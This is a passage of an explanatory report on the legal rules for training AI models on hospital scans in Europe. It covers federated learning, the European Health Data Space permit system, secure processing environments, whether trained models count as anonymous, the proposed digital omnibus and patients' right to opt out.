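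Hospitals therefore need the same clauses on permitted purposes and derived models as in an ordinary data deal. They can enforce these clauses more easily because the training runs on their own computers. A hospital can inspect the training code before it runs, log every round and refuse the next one if the coordinator breaks the terms. The Royal Free could do none of this once its records had left.

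Federated learning doesn't settle the question of consent either. A hospital that uses its own computers to train a company's model is still using patients' scans for a purpose other than their care. In Europe it needs legal grounds for this under the GDPR and normally has to tell the patients. Without that, the training is unauthorised even though no image has left the hospital. People who reject any commercial reuse of their scans would probably object to federated training too.

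### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for sharing health records across the EU. Part of it covers patients' own care, such as when a Spanish doctor opens a Danish patient's file. The rest governs secondary use, including training AI.

Under the European Health Data Space law, hospitals and other organisations that hold health data will have to provide it when a public authority has approved an application to use it. They will no longer be able to refuse because they dislike the applicant or had hoped to sell the same scans to someone else. Individual researchers and very small businesses are exempt from this duty unless their country decides otherwise.

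The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The law enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the European Commission to set technical rules for secure environments |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of scans in ordinary health records, medical registries and biobanks |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of scans from clinical trials and research cohorts; exchange of scans between countries for patients' own care |

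A chest X-ray taken in routine care becomes available for AI training two years before doctors in other EU countries have a right to see it through the new system. The duty to share data from research cohorts starts only after the researchers first publish their results.

The Commission is still writing the detailed rules. It has asked for comments on the technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems (forschungsdaten.info, *Bitte um Rückmeldungen zum Entwurf eines Rechtsakts*). Three recent implementing acts are the first to set out how parts of the infrastructure must work, according to *EHDS* on the Dutch site ICT&health.

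The European Health Data Space does not replace private agreements. *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing ways of sharing data remain available and keep their own rules. A European imaging chain could still make a deal like I-MED's, subject to the GDPR.

### Applying for a permit

Each country names at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data. A company that wants to train a model on scans applies to one of these bodies, even if the scans are in several countries. It has to name the people who will work with the data, describe the purpose and the expected benefit, and explain how it will prevent misuse.

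The access body gives applicants anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose. If an applicant shows that it isn't, the body provides pseudonymised data, but the applicant never receives the key that links codes to patients. Most imaging projects will probably need pseudonymised scans, since a model can hardly learn to read images from averages.

If a company applied on the first possible day, 26 March 2029, it could expect a decision by 26 June. The hospitals would then have three months to deliver the scans, and the access body two more months to make them available, so training could start by 26 November. The law allows extensions for both the decision and the delivery, which could delay the start to 26 May 2030, or later if the access body sets a longer timetable, so a private deal may well be quicker.

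A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The access body must publish every application and, within 30 working days, every decision. Patients could therefore look up which company is training on their hospital's scans, which I-MED's patients could not do.

### Permitted and banned purposes

The permitted purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices. The work must be part of scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Companies qualify on the same terms as universities.

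A program that detects collapsed lungs clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a general chatbot does if its developer wants X-rays only as one more kind of training data. The developer could say that doctors will use the chatbot, and the access body would have to decide whether that makes the project health research.

The law bans using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set insurance premiums or refuse cover, to choose between job applicants, or to advertise. It also bans using the data to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons, and any use that breaks national ethics rules.

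The ban covers the permit holder's purpose. A model trained for diagnosis might later reach an insurer, and the law does not specify what happens then. An access body could add a permit condition forbidding sale of the model for banned uses, and it would be sensible to do so routinely.

### Inside the secure processing environment

Approved users can analyse the scans only in a secure processing environment, a computer system that does not let them download the data. The operator logs who does what and keeps the access logs for at least a year. Only the people named in the permit may enter, each with their own login. Two leaks from UK Biobank's platform reportedly involved people who had used other people's accounts.

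According to Schlünder and colleagues, users cannot install software themselves, and the operator may have to approve their scripts before upload. Users also may not use mobile phones or record the screen in or around the environment. Not every environment will be able to handle high-resolution scans or provide the graphics processors that training needs, so developers should ask before applying.

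Before anything is exported, the access body has to check that it contains no personal data, which nobody did for exports from UK Biobank's platform. This safeguard depends on careful checking, and the access bodies may have thousands of files to review.

A large hospital can keep the scans in-house. If it runs a secure environment and has staff who can assess applications, its country may designate it a trusted data holder. The hospital then assesses applications and proposes a decision, but the access body makes the final one.

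This arrangement resembles federated learning. Schlünder and colleagues say that, under the access bodies' supervision, users can analyse data in several environments without combining the data. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the law, sets out tentative requirements for this in *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026). It adds that the law does not oblige anyone to offer federated computing, which it calls an active research area.

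Checking exports will be one difficulty, because in federated training an update leaves every environment in every round, and officials cannot examine hundreds of files per hospital by hand. Access bodies would need to check updates automatically or approve them in advance under conditions such as secure aggregation.

### Whether the trained model may leave

The European Health Data Space regulation allows users to download only non-personal data, but it does not specify whether a trained model qualifies. An official can read a table of averages and check that it describes no single patient. A model file can't be checked this way, because it holds millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. It can still contain patients' data, either because the model memorised some scans or because someone misused the file to take data out.

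The better reading of the rules is that a model may leave the secure environment if the developer can show that it contains no personal data. Lawmakers expressly listed the training of AI in medical devices as a permitted purpose, which would make little sense if no model could ever reach a clinic, but that permission does not override the rule on downloads. Extracting personal data from a secure environment can bring a developer a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

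British research environments have dealt for longer with the risk that a trained model may contain identifiable data. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) therefore start with steps to take before a project begins. Under HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, researchers in Dundee document every step of their analysis, and staff then judge how safe the model is from its type and training settings.

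European access bodies could adopt a similar procedure. The developer would state in its application what kind of model it wants to export, and staff would test the finished model for signs of memorisation before it leaves the environment. A model that fails could be retrained with differential privacy or kept in the environment for research only, though the second option is of little use to a company that wants a product.

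### When a model counts as anonymous

Access bodies will probably look to data protection law for a test. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

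Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* summarises the test. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, or extract their personal data by querying it. A developer can choose how to show this, and might offer the results of attempted attacks or evidence about how it trained the model.

A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion does not cover special category data, which include health data. Hospitals therefore have no decision from the board on when a company may train on health data, though the opinion's test for anonymity is still the best guide available.

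The opinion also limits a hospital's options after unlawful training. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the board considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later use. A developer that took scans without legal grounds could therefore face a penalty for the training while its customers continue to use the product. The hospital would then have to rely more on its contract, if it has one, than on the privacy regulator.

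In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation for public consultation, which are due to replace a 2014 opinion. Under the draft, whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them, according to Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen (2026) in *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, welcomes this approach but finds the resulting procedure too burdensome.

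On this approach, the same model file might be anonymous when held by a hospital that cannot look inside it, but personal data once it is on a public website, where anyone can attack it. An access body might therefore let a few named hospitals have a model but not allow it to be published on Hugging Face.

### Pseudonymised scans after the 2025 ruling

Under the CJEU ruling of September 2025, coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. A federated learning coordinator that receives only masked updates, and has no way to link them to a patient, could therefore argue that it holds no personal data. The hospital cannot use this argument, because it holds the names. It still has to inform patients when it takes their scans, so if it already plans to train a model with a company, it should tell them then.

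A company working in a secure environment might also argue that coded scans are not personal data in its hands, since only the access body has the key, and that it should be free to download them. This argument is unlikely to work. Schlünder and colleagues expect that data about individual people, even without identifying details, will usually fall short of anonymity and have to stay inside the environment. The experiments with chest X-rays support them, because a company that holds another, named X-ray of the same patient does not need the key to identify that patient.

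### The proposed digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information that could identify a person would not necessarily be personal data for every organisation that holds it. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, considered that this went further than the court's ruling and warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

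The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's present definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The position also clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data in AI training and allows the use of sensitive data for training with new safeguards.

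The privacy group noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, thinks the Council is backing away from simplifying the GDPR rules. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the position to cause further argument.

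None of this was law by late October. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position and then negotiate a final text with the Council. Until then, a hospital should base its plans on the current GDPR and the court's ruling. If the Council's version prevails, companies will still have to treat many coded scans as personal data, but may find it easier to justify training on them.

### Objections from hospitals and patients

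Hospitals have reason to complain that the new system takes away their choice over who uses their data. A hospital that has spent years having specialists label its scans may have to hand them to a competitor of the start-up it helped to found. It can ask the access body to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but the access body decides whether and how. Fees may cover the cost of preparing the data but leave no room for profit.

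The reply is that opening an archive to every qualified applicant on the same terms removes the conflict of interest in deals like I-MED's, because no single company can buy exclusive access. A public authority also assesses the application, a job that might previously have fallen to the hospital's managers. The hospital gives up possible income, but patients may get better products from several developers than from one.

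The burden on staff is harder to address. Hospitals have three months to extract the right scans and can face daily penalties if they miss the deadline. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2025) doubts that they are ready. In a consultation on draft guidance about data minimisation and anonymisation, it rated its current capacity to apply the recommendations at 1, apparently the lowest mark, and asked for more practical tools.

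*Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use* criticises the law's key concepts as ambiguous and its governance system as untested. Two countries could reach opposite decisions on the same model, and TEHDAS2 acknowledges that countries still need to harmonise their privacy criteria. A developer seeking data from several countries might then apply wherever it expects the most lenient answer.

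Another provision, which may be awkward for hospitals, requires organisations that hold non-personal health data to make them available through open databases. A hospital that declares a set of chest X-rays anonymous could therefore have to publish it, and anyone could then match the images or train on them. This is a reason to use the word "anonymous" sparingly.

The new system does not require patients' consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out has three weaknesses. It does not affect permits that the access body has already issued, so if Anna Berg opted out in June 2029, a company with a permit from May could still use her X-ray for up to ten years. It works only if someone can still find her scans in the dataset. Countries may also override it for certain public-health tasks and important public research, though an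 ordinary company could not use that exception for its own product.

The opt-out may also give many people too little choice, because the law does not oblige countries to let patients refuse companies while accepting universities. Without that option, the many respondents in the Dutch survey who would refuse companies but not hospitals would have to allow both or neither. A country could offer a separate choice for commercial use, and the survey suggests this would keep far more scans available for public research.

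An opt-out probably keeps more scans available than asking for consent would, but it is fair only if patients know about it. The law requires countries to provide an accessible and easily understandable way to opt out and to tell the public about the access bodies. It does not require hospitals to give each patient a form before a scan, when most people would notice the option.
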